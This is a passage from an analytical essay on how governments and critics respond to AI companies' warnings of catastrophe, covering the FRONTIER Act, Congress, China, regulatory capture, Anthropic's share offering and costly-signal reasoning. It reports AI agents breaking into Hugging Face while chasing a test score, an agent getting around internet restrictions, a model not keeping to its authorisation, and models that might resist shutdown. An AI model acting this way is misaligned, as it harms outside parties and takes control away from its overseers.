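- Very large developers would also accept continuing assessment by outside organisations that the Commerce Department licenses.
- The commerce secretary could order any frontier developer to suspend or restrict work on a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".

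A company that ignored such an order could face civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Los Angeles Times was presumably referring to this emergency power when it wrote that the bill contained a "kill switch". A separate proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to maintain the technical means to shut down their systems.

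The Frontier Act's definition of catastrophe covers events far smaller than human extinction. BillTrack50's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) summarises it as a foreseeable risk that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in property damage, for instance by helping someone make a weapon or by evading control. A member of Congress can therefore vote for the bill without believing anything Coxon or Hubinger said about extinction. That probably helps explain the range of its supporters, who include the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the Trump ally Anna Paulina Luna, according to the Los Angeles Times.

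The FRONTIER Act's sponsors treated safety and the race as compatible. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Obernolte promises that the bill will keep the United States "the global leader in AI", and Trahan says it will protect the public without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive. Houchin calls guardrails necessary "to stay ahead of our adversaries". They accept Trump's aim of leading in AI but disagree with him about whether rules get in the way.

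The bill has not moved far. In September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote of the full House in December. By 18 November, 11 of the House's 435 members had co-sponsored it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The main dispute is over state laws. The bill would replace state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk with federal ones. Trahan's office told Saxena that this includes the safety laws California, New York and Illinois have already passed.

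By the end of November Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also make developers disclose and audit their use of recursive self-improvement. These changes bring the bill closer to Amodei's plan, but the reported changes do not include a waiting period like the one he wants.

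### Johnson, Jeffries and the rest of Congress

On 13 September, the day after Amodei called for pacing, the leaders of both parties in the House responded on television. Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, told CNN that the companies were free to slow down but that Congress must not impose an emergency moratorium. "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us," he said, according to TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*. He told NBC that he would not rush through a law that gave China an edge.

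Johnson agreed that Congress has to deal with the risks and did not accuse anyone of inventing them, so his answer is not strictly a dismissal. But he rejected something that Amodei had not asked for and that the Frontier Act, already before the House, does not contain. Johnson's objection applies better to Sanders, who had announced ten days earlier that he would propose a ban on superintelligence.

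Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic minority leader, accused Johnson of moving too slowly. He called for "decisive congressional action immediately" in line with what leading figures in AI were saying, according to Scripps News' *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*. But NDTV's *US Lawmakers Agree AI Needs Regulation, Differ On How To Do It* reports that he gave no details when ABC asked which restrictions he would support. Jeffries was in opposition seven weeks before an election and, unlike Johnson, who decided what the House voted on, could demand speed without choosing a bill.

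Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the autumn recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). By 17 September, Obernolte was already discussing what might happen when the House returned in November.

The Senate did no better. A bipartisan safety bill looked ready for introduction in mid-September (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*), but the talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, who already had a bill, pressed their leaders for a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). When Trump and the company heads announced their Accord on 29 September, Johnson stood beside them and promised "steady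 hands" but no legislation (Roll Call, 2026, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*).

Sanders and the Texas Democrat Greg Casar proposed a bill that goes much further than any of these. Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that it would ban superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet department to police the industry. Advanced AI development would have to pause until the new regulator exists. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without authorisation, and to keep running when a human tries to shut it down. If a model had to meet only one of the criteria rather than all of them, the ban could cover existing models, because Anthropic says that its current models already speed up its research, and OpenAI's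 models broke into Hugging Face in July.

The midterm elections on 3 November gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, with Jeffries set to become speaker. Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, is in line to chair the committee that holds the Frontier Act, according to Keith (2026), in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*. Any bill that has not passed by early January lapses, so Trahan would probably have to reintroduce hers.

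She would then have to get it past Trump. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate would have to join every Democrat. In early December there was still no clear consensus on what a final law should contain, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

Both party leaders already support one part of Amodei's plan, the restrictions on chip sales. Lau and colleagues report that Johnson and Jeffries each backed adding them to the annual defence bill after a scandal over the Nvidia chief executive's relationship with a suspected Chinese agent. Congress may adopt the restrictions without the slowdown that Amodei meant them to accompany.

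### Brussels and the United Nations

The European Commission called for global AI rules in the same week that Trump told reporters he had no concerns about extinction (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). The EU has good reason to want them. Its own law binds any company that offers a model in Europe, but the most capable models come from the United States and China, and the EU can't control how companies there train them or use them internally. Global rules would also hold Europe back less than they would the United States or China, since it has no developer at the frontier.

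On 23 September 2026 Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council and urged it to act. In July 2023 Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had told the Council at a meeting called by Britain that governments should not leave the development of AI to private companies alone. The speakers in 2026 were more senior, and their request was more urgent.

The UN Security Council can pass resolutions that bind every country, but the United States and China can each veto them. An appeal to the Council therefore still depends on the two governments that the executives most need to persuade. Trump was still rejecting international regulation two months later.

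### China's answer to Amodei

Chinese officials responded within two days to Amodei's September essay. When a reporter asked about it at a press conference on 14 September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). The state-run newspaper Global Times had gone further the day before, in an editorial that said the essay was about global security on the surface but "in essence, a 'Cold War playbook' for the AI sector".

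The newspaper's charge has some basis. Amodei asked for the chip restrictions and wrote that a Chinese lead would pose a grave danger to the world, though he also wrote that global pacing would require China's cooperation. Whether or not the danger is real, China's government has an obvious reason to suspect his request to slow down when he is also asking the United States to cut off China's supply of chips.

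In the passages that The Korea Times quotes, neither Guo nor the Global Times editorial denied that AI could cause a catastrophe. Guo objected to what Amodei said about China. The editorial comes close to dismissal, because it treats the safety argument as a cover for holding China back. Trump made a similar claim that week when he spoke of a conspiracy to hold America back.

China's government has also voiced worries about AI. In its October 2023 global governance initiative, it called for AI to always remain under human control, and it signed the Bletchley declaration a few weeks later. On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, a top security official, published an essay warning that AI in the hands of hostile forces could threaten China's political, institutional and ideological security as well as its critical infrastructure, The Korea Times reports. Chen's fear for infrastructure overlaps with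 Amodei's, but his fear for ideological security is about the Communist Party's hold on power.

Chinese officials say they want more cooperation on international rules, under terms that would end the chip restrictions. Lin Jian, another Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that all parties should "hold on to the bottom line of security" and that China opposes technological blockades (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026*). Four days later, he announced that 29 countries had signed the founding agreement of a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had championed (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 20, 2026*). He presented it mainly as a way to give developing countries a greater voice and access to the technology. These are the government's descriptions of its own aims, and they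 do not show how far it would restrain its own developers.

### Which explanations survive the comparison?

| Who | Country, party and date | Relation to the industry | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunak | Britain, Conservative, 2023 | Home of Google DeepMind; relied on the companies' cooperation | A summit and voluntary testing |
| Biden | United States, Democrat, 2023 | Home of most frontier developers | A compulsory duty to report |
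| Von der Leyen | European Union, centre-right, 2023 | Few frontier developers | Backed a binding law already under way |
| Trump | United States, Republican, 2025–26 | Home of most frontier developers | Revoked the duty; later agreed voluntary measures |
| Johnson | United States, Republican, 2026 | The same | Companies may slow down; no hurried law |
| Jeffries | United States, Democrat, 2026 | The same | Immediate action, unspecified |
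| Obernolte and Trahan | United States, one from each party, 2026 | The same | A bill with audits and emergency powers |
| China's government | Communist Party, 2026 | Home of the closest rivals | Rejected Amodei's plan as hostile; wants global governance |

Party explains only part of the difference in how leaders responded. Sunak and von der Leyen both come from the centre-right, and three of the Frontier Act's six original sponsors are Republicans. The sharpest partisan contrast is between Johnson and Jeffries, and their different jobs could account for much of it. Once Jeffries is speaker, he will have to choose which bill gets a vote, and it will be easier to tell how much of his urgency came from being in opposition.

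Having an AI industry to protect seems to matter, but it does not determine the outcome. The EU, which had the least industry to protect, passed the strictest law. Even so, France, Germany and Italy had tried in November 2023 to replace the binding duties for general-purpose models with codes of conduct, when France and Germany had promising young AI companies of their own. But Biden governed the country with the most industry to protect and still imposed a duty.

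The date is a better guide to a government's response than either of these. In 2025, Britain and the United States both dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes, the United States abolished its reporting duty, and the European Commission proposed delaying part of its AI law. New parties had taken power in London and Washington, but von der Leyen still led the Commission, so a change of leader can't be the whole explanation. All three had begun to worry more about economic growth and falling behind. The comparison does not show whether they had also stopped believing the warnings.

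Biden's officials also feared losing to China. In September 2022 his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The administration restricted chip sales to China the next month and tightened the restrictions on 17 October 2023, less than two weeks before Biden signed his order on AI safety. So fear of losing to China does not by itself stop a president from regulating AI developers.

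But Biden never had to choose between safety and speed in the way Amodei's plan would require. Filing a report takes a company some staff time but does not delay its next model. The Frontier Act's sponsors likewise promise that their audits will not slow innovation. None of the governments compared here has yet made its developers wait, and a leader who fears China could accept everything in Biden's order and still refuse to impose a delay.

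## Why would a leader doubt companies that warn about their own product?

A government would want good evidence that the danger is real before delaying its own companies, and much of that evidence comes from the companies themselves. Their staff can study the newest models months before anyone else, and their executives own shares whose price depends on what people believe about those models. Leaders can reasonably distrust warnings from people in that position, but some of the reasons that leaders and critics give are much better than others.

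### Warnings as advertising

When an executive says that AI could end civilisation, he also tells investors how powerful he thinks his product is. O'Sullivan argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that executives who warn of extinction make themselves look indispensable and justify valuations that their companies' profits do not support. They also draw attention away from present harms, such as software that monitors warehouse workers, towards a catastrophe nobody can yet observe. The historian Lee Vinsel calls this kind of thing "criti-hype", meaning criticism that repeats an industry's boasts as fears.

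Quartz pointed out that Anthropic updated Claude on the same January day that Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*. It called the timing "marketing-grade" but acknowledged that the argument might be sincere. AI companies update their products so often that the coincidence proves little.

Warning that a product is dangerous is also an odd way to sell it. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker complained on the podcast *All-In* that Amodei was helping to turn the public against AI, and that this fed opposition to data centres and made business harder for the whole industry. Amodei replied that the public's distrust had deeper causes, and that a fairer criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*).

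A reputation for dangerous models can also cost a company sales. In June the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, and a similar directive had already forced Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

Investors and officials may still react differently from the public. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the industry's claims, thinks that people who warned of imminent human-level AI gave the companies "essentially free publicity". In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he adds that they also encouraged the White House to see language models as critical to the nation's survival. A leader can accept that AI is as powerful as the warnings imply but dismiss the claim that it is dangerous. Trump appears to do this, praising AI's power and playing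 down its danger. The warnings could have the effects Marcus describes even if everyone who gave them was sincere.

### Rules that favour the companies that ask for them

*Regulatory capture* occurs when some or all of the firms in a regulated industry shape its rules to their own advantage. A testing requirement that is a small expense for Anthropic, for example, might ruin a start-up.

On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser, replied to a post by Anthropic's Jack Clark by accusing the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

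Anthropic had backed SB 53, California's law on safety disclosure and whistleblowers. Amodei answered a week later that the law affects only companies with revenue above $500 million, according to The Decoder, which also reports that no other major AI company openly supported the bill. If large technology companies generally saw such rules as a way to keep out start-ups, more of them would probably have supported it. Instead, several of their trade groups opposed the bill or demanded changes, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

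Sacks has not always accused Anthropic of trying to shut out competitors. In March 2026 he allowed that its motives might be ideological instead, according to the advocacy site MRC Free Speech America (2026). He still opposed any system that required companies to get Washington's permission to release a model. In August he called such a system "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers, and predicted long queues for approval while China carried on without the wait. According to Kahn, Amodei told Sacks and other critics that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors.

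On 13 September, the day after Amodei called for pacing, Sacks told him and Altman to do it without asking for anything in return. Their companies had a duopoly at the frontier, he wrote, so they could slow it down by themselves. He accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and of seeking an approval process that would override their liability for harmful products. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces the post, in which he says a refusal to slow down would expose the whole campaign as regulatory capture or "an election-season psyop".

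Sacks told the two companies to "agree not to build" superintelligence, but American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. Either company could slow down alone, though they might not be able to do so together without some assurance from the government, which is one of the things Sacks told them to stop asking for.

Sacks's charge is also weaker if Anthropic and OpenAI are as far ahead as he says, because a rule that covers only the most capable models would mainly burden those two. It might still help Anthropic against OpenAI, or against a rival that catches up later, because Anthropic already has evaluators in its offices and would have less to change. Under Amodei's November outline, companies would remain liable for carelessness even if they followed the rules, which directly addresses Sacks's point about liability.

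### What the record of lobbying shows

AI companies do influence policy. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. Fifteen said the industry exerts influence by setting the agenda, and 13 said it does so through advocacy. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that overemphasize some goals. These concerns are nearly the opposite of Sacks's, though the study reports informed opinions rather than measurements.

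Time reported in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023) that OpenAI had asked European officials not to classify general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk, and that the draft the European Parliament approved did not classify them that way. In the United States, the voluntary promises Biden obtained in July 2023 covered only models more powerful than any then available. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, observed that this matched what companies such as OpenAI had lobbied for, and that it largely excused them from answering for products they were already selling.

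In 2024, Anthropic helped shape revisions to SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill. The changes removed a proposed state agency for frontier models and limited the state's power to sue before any harm occurred. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill.

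Legislators also softened SB 53 before it passed. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and let developers keep risk assessments of internally used models out of public view. The Assembly's list of amendments doesn't include who requested them, so crediting Anthropic or its opponents would be a guess.

In the cases where a company's role is on record, the company used its influence to weaken or narrow the rules. None of these cases shows a developer using a safety rule to shut out a rival. No federal law of the kind Amodei wants exists yet, so Sacks's charge combines a prediction about what such a law would do with a suspicion about why Amodei wants it.

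### The share offering

Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing on 26 October 2026, about six weeks after Amodei called for pacing. The Korea Times' *Anthropic files for potentially biggest IPO ever despite CEO's AI risk warning* (2026) reported that the listing could raise up to $100 billion. The market valued the company at $2 trillion when trading began on 19 November, according to The New Republic's *Is the Anthropic IPO Really the Last Act of a Desperate Class?* The magazine noted that Amodei had written in 2024 that too much "talking your book", or promoting one's own investments, is bad for the soul.

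The listing cannot explain why Amodei warns about AI, because he signed the statement on extinction more than three years earlier. Alberto makes a similar point and considers him mostly honest. The listing could still have influenced when he spoke and what he proposed. Shareholders in a company that is already ahead might welcome an industry-wide slowdown, but they would probably worry if Anthropic slowed down alone.

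Critics and defenders can both find support in Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes the company to investors. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages cover risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages in SpaceX's. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports almost 70,000 words on risk, more than four times as many as Meta used in its filing. Anthropic wrote that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models might resist shutdown.

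However, companies have to disclose risks to investors, and Jay Ritter of the University of Florida told CBS News, in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, that long lists are common. The length may reflect legal caution as much as fear. Zvi Mowshowitz read the filing closely for thezvi and thought, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger. If he is right, the company sounded calmer when asking investors for money than Amodei does in his essays, which is a better reason for doubt than the timing.

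### "If they believed it, they would stop"

According to Fortune (2026), Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September, said that Anthropic's staff understand the risks well but are "locked in a race to get there first". He said they justify racing with the theory that no rival would act as responsibly as they will.

On 18 November, the day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Amodei had signed the same organisation's warning about extinction in 2023. The new statement's signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI development to go faster, according to Exame's *A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura* (2026). They accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while competing to build it first, and of weakening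 its commitments.

The second accusation has a factual basis. In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic promised not to train or release models beyond certain levels of risk without adequate protections, even if competitors went ahead. It dropped that promise in February 2026. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that when Coxon resigned, a spokesperson said Anthropic had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", and the company pointed to the same policy. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself.

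Still, a company can sincerely warn about AI while continuing to build it. If Anthropic believes that AI is dangerous and that a less careful company would take its place if it stopped, it has a reason to continue. A company that only wanted to win would also continue, so outsiders learn little about Anthropic's beliefs from its decision to keep building. They learn more from the commitments it drops, because those were supposed to hold even when competition made them inconvenient.

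### Alarms that looked overdone

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text. It withheld the full version for fear that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. Critics accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and published the whole model in November, when it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Amodei co-wrote the GPT-2 paper and Clark was OpenAI's policy director, so a sceptical leader may feel that the same people have raised a false alarm before.

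GPT-2 is a weaker precedent than it looks. OpenAI described the staged release as an experiment and was worried about misleading text, a much less serious harm than extinction. The public also lost very little from the company's caution. The episode does suggest that developers can misjudge how people will use a new model, and a leader could reasonably apply that lesson to developers' forecasts in 2026.

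The sceptics have also made mistakes. In August 2025 Sacks argued that apocalyptic predictions were overblown because models needed constant prompting and checking, and were "still at zero" at setting their own objectives (Fortune, 2025). Eleven months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company nobody had told them to attack. The attack shows that models can do damage without a person directing each step. It does not settle whether AI can form its own aims, because the agents were still pursuing a good score on a test.

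### What experts expect

A leader who distrusts the companies can turn to other experts, but their forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive can be decades later. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that it might be only one or two years away. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predicting events) expected it in 2047, both assuming that it arrives this century. The institute's definition is demanding because AI must outperform a top professional in every mainly non-physical job. The institute also thinks recent test results suggest that its experts are underestimating progress.

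Estimates of the chance of extinction vary just as widely, although the best-known surveys predate today's models. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, found that the median respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while superforecasters put it at 0.38%. The two groups debated for months, but neither changed its estimate much.

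Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, yet he calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He co-founded a company developing a different approach, so he too has a commercial interest. Marcus wrote in 2025 that predictions of human-level AI within two or three years did not pass "the sniff test". One of his reasons was that models still failed at simple tasks such as counting letters, though some of his examples quickly became outdated.

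This disagreement is a good reason to doubt anyone who claims to know the date or the probability, but it gives much less support to Trump's claim that the warnings describe "things that won't happen". Even the superforecasters put the chance at about one in 260, and Marcus wants far more work on safety because he thinks 10 or 20 years would not be a long time to prepare.

### Why talk is cheap

Economists use the term *cheap talk* for statements that speakers lose nothing by making and listeners cannot check. When deciding how much weight to give a company's warning, a leader should ask how likely the company would be to give it if there were no serious danger.

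Suppose, using invented numbers, that before hearing any warning a leader thinks there is a 10% chance the danger is serious. In 1,000 such situations, the danger would be serious in 100 and not in the other 900. If a company would warn 90% of the time when the danger is serious and 60% of the time when it is not, the leader would hear 90 justified warnings and 540 unjustified ones. Only about 14% of the 630 warnings would be justified.

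A *costly signal* is an act that would be too expensive for someone who did not believe what they were saying. Suppose the leader starts with a 10% belief that the danger is serious, or 100 cases in 1,000. Suppose also that the company would take an expensive step with probability 0.5 if the danger were serious, but only 0.05 if it were not. The company would then take the step in 50 of the 100 serious cases and 45 of the 900 others, so seeing it would raise the leader's belief to about 53%.

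| What the leader observes (illustrative figures) | Probability if the danger is serious | Probability if it is not | Belief afterwards, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning | 0.9 | 0.6 | About 14% |
| A step that costs the company a lot | 0.5 | 0.05 | About 53% |
| The same step, when it is also good business | 0.5 | 0.4 | About 12% |

The last row shows that a leader learns almost nothing from the step if the company would probably have taken it anyway for other reasons. The calculation also assumes that the company can tell whether the danger is serious. A costly step is evidence of what the company believes, and the company may be mistaken.

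### Did the pauses of 2026 cost enough?

Both leading companies have delayed their own work in ways that might make their warnings more credible. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept some of its largest runs on hold for longer. In late September it again paused training of its most capable models, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Anthropic later postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

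Sacks thinks such restraint is "simply good business". In his September post, he argued that customers already punish companies whose models behave unpredictably, and that a damaging cyberattack could expose the developers to enormous lawsuits. On this view, the companies present product improvements as altruism.

His explanation fits GPT-6.1 Astra best. Few businesses would want to give an agent access to their systems if it might ignore instructions, so OpenAI had a good commercial reason to hold the model back even if there was no risk of catastrophe. The case resembles the last row of the table.

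The training pauses are harder to explain this way, because customers do not use a model while OpenAI is still training it. But another escape could have brought lawsuits, and OpenAI had just been publicly embarrassed. Anthropic's delay looks like a bigger sacrifice, since Amodei said that no security incident had prompted it and competitors could use the time to catch up. But one of its purposes was to protect the new model from theft, which also benefits shareholders. These steps are stronger evidence than the essays are that the companies find their current models hard to control, but they are weak evidence of a risk of extinction.

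Sacks's explanation can be right only if models behave in unauthorised ways often enough for companies to give up "some raw power" to prevent it.

Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on government approval. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that the EU has already extended strict liability to software, effective 9 December 2026. Liability gives a company a good reason to prevent harm it could afford to pay for. It is less useful against a catastrophe, because the damages could exceed everything the company owns, and in the worst case nobody would survive to sue.

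A company could send a clearer signal by holding back a model that worked well and customers wanted, solely because of what its successors might do. The government ordered the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so that suspension is not an example.

### Witnesses with less to gain

Scientists such as Hinton and Bengio do not sell frontier models, so Sacks's account of the companies' motives does not apply to them. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. But some critics question the independence of the wider field. Grba (2025) points out in *Insidious Imaginaries* that research on existential risk attracted money from the technology industry, which may have influenced which questions scholars study. Independent scientists also make mistakes. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still employ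 radiologists.

Employees who resign are more persuasive in one respect, because they give something up. PBS (2026) reports that Coxon spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic and left before his Anthropic shares vested, shortly before the company listed at a vast valuation. Amodei's written warnings required no comparable sacrifice. But the companies employ thousands of people, and a few would probably resign in alarm even if the danger were small. Their departures attract more attention than the decisions of colleagues who stay. Coxon's resignation is stronger evidence because Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him.

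Outside evaluators should be the best answer to the problem, since they can check the companies' claims directly. But Sacks disputes that one such evaluator, METR, is independent, and calls it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". METR did publish an account of the Hugging Face attack that embarrassed OpenAI, so it does not just say what companies want to hear, but it depends on them for access. Britain's AI Security Institute is harder to accuse of having a financial interest because taxpayers fund it, although it too relies on developers to let it test their models.

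### Distrust as a reason to regulate

Some of the companies' harshest critics want more regulation. Dave Karpf, a political scientist who has written about technology executives' manifestos for years, believes Amodei means what he says. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he nevertheless argues that Amodei's concern comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". He also thinks Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic, which could revise them whenever they got in its way.

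Karpf's main example is the plan for embedded evaluators. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent. Banks accept those supervisors because the government requires them to and can impose heavy fines. Karpf expects evaluators without that backing to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. By his account, Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so a skilled evaluator earning a fraction of that would be tempted to apply for one.

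Karpf and Sacks both distrust METR and Amodei's proposals, but Sacks wants to leave the companies to the market and the courts, while Karpf wants public authorities to write and enforce the rules. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies liable.

Amodei's November outline, published two months after Karpf's article, partly addresses this objection because it would let public authorities block a model. The White House Accord relies on auditors whom the companies hire, an arrangement Karpf compares to Enron's.

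## What does a leader stand to lose by acting on the warnings?

A president could believe everything Amodei says about the danger and still refuse to slow AI down. A slowdown could hurt economic growth and lose him donors and the goodwill of his own party, and these losses would come long before anyone could tell whether he had been right.

### Costs now, benefits nobody sees

When a government prevents a catastrophe, voters see only what they gave up to prevent it. Opponents can say there was never any danger, and the government can't easily prove them wrong.

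Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra measured a milder form of this problem in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) by comparing American presidential election results with federal spending on disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief money after a disaster but not for money spent preparing for one, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. The reward for preventing an AI catastrophe is probably smaller still, because nobody has seen one, while most voters have at least seen pictures of a flood.

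A leader also has less reason to act against a disaster he expects after he leaves office. Trump's term ends in January 2029. But Amodei fears serious damage within 6 to 12 months, and a president who believed that would expect voters to blame him. Short-term thinking therefore explains inaction best when the leader already considers the danger remote. There is no record of Trump or Johnson reasoning this way, so this motive is an inference from how elections work.

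### AI's share of growth and of the stock market

The economic motive is better documented, because Trump has stated it himself. In November 2025 he argued that AI investment made the American economy the "hottest" in the world and that a patchwork of state rules could slow it, Mugglehead reports. *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (The Spokesman-Review, 2026) reports that he and his advisers took the growth figures as proof of a renaissance that regulation must not hold back.

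The figures are disputed. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated that computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025. Goldman Sachs economists later said AI investment made "basically zero" difference over the whole year. Imports explain much of the gap. Gross domestic product (GDP) counts only what a country produces at home, so statisticians subtract the chips and servers that American companies buy from Asia. Such equipment makes up about three-quarters of the cost of a data centre.

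Estimates for 2026 are also sensitive to imports. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that economists at the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, found that AI spending contributed about 0.73 percentage points of the first quarter's 2.1% annualised growth before they allowed for imports. Growth reached 4.3% in the third quarter, the fastest pace in three years, and Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026) attributes much of the upward revision to AI. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) cites an estimate that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 points off third-quarter growth. The same equipment also counts as investment, which largely offsets the imports, so the estimate does not mean that AI shrank the economy.

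Falling share prices might hurt a president more than reduced construction. Capital Economics, a research firm, estimates that a 10% annual drop in AI spending would cut economic growth by only about 0.1 percentage points. Its economist Stephen Brown told CBS News (*Data centers are unpopular*, 2026) that rising share prices were adding about 0.5 points to growth in 2026, because richer households spend more. If the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell by 20%, he said, share prices would instead subtract about 0.5 points.

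On 5 November, two days after the midterms, investors showed how they might react to a slowdown. American shares lost $3.2 trillion in value that day, according to The Irish Times' *US stocks drop sharply as Democrats win raises fears about AI investment* (2026), and fund managers blamed the prospect of new regulation and opposition to data centres. By the end of the month the Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by technology companies, was about 17% below its October record, The Business Times' *Nasdaq-100 slides into correction as AI doubts and inflation collide* (2026) reports. The later losses are harder to attribute to the election, because investors were also worried about inflation, a scandal at Nvidia, and whether AI companies were worth their prices.

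None of these estimates measures what pacing would cost. Amodei's plan would let companies keep selling their current models and building data centres. It would delay better models, and the economic damage would depend largely on how much of today's investment will pay off only if those models arrive soon.

### Campaign money

Much of the industry's election spending goes through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited money on American elections but cannot give directly to federal candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and wants light federal rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife are also among its biggest donors.

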